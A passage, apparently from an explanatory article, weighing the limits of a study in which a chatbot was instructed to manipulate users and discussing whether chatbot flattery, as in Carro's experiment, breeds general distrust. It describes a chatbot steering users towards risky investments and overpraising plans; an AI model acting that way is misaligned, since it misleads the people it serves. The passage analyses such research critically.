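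The researchers collected the second set of ratings after telling everyone that the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them. Ratings could therefore have fallen because of the conversation, the disclosure or both, and the declines don't show what people conclude when they detect manipulation on their own. Nobody talked to an honest chatbot, so the study also can't show whether the warnings would have made people reject good advice as well as bad. The researchers recorded people's AI literacy and how often they used AI, but they don't report whether either changed how people responded to the warnings.

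Flattery might cause less of this general distrust, because a chatbot that overpraises a café plan seems less sinister than one that secretly steers its user towards risky investments. But it might cause more if people decide that every chatbot flatters them. The people in Carro's experiment who planned to go back to standard ChatGPT hadn't drawn that conclusion, but they could blame the flattery on an unusual version. Someone who catches their everyday chatbot flattering them can't explain it that way.
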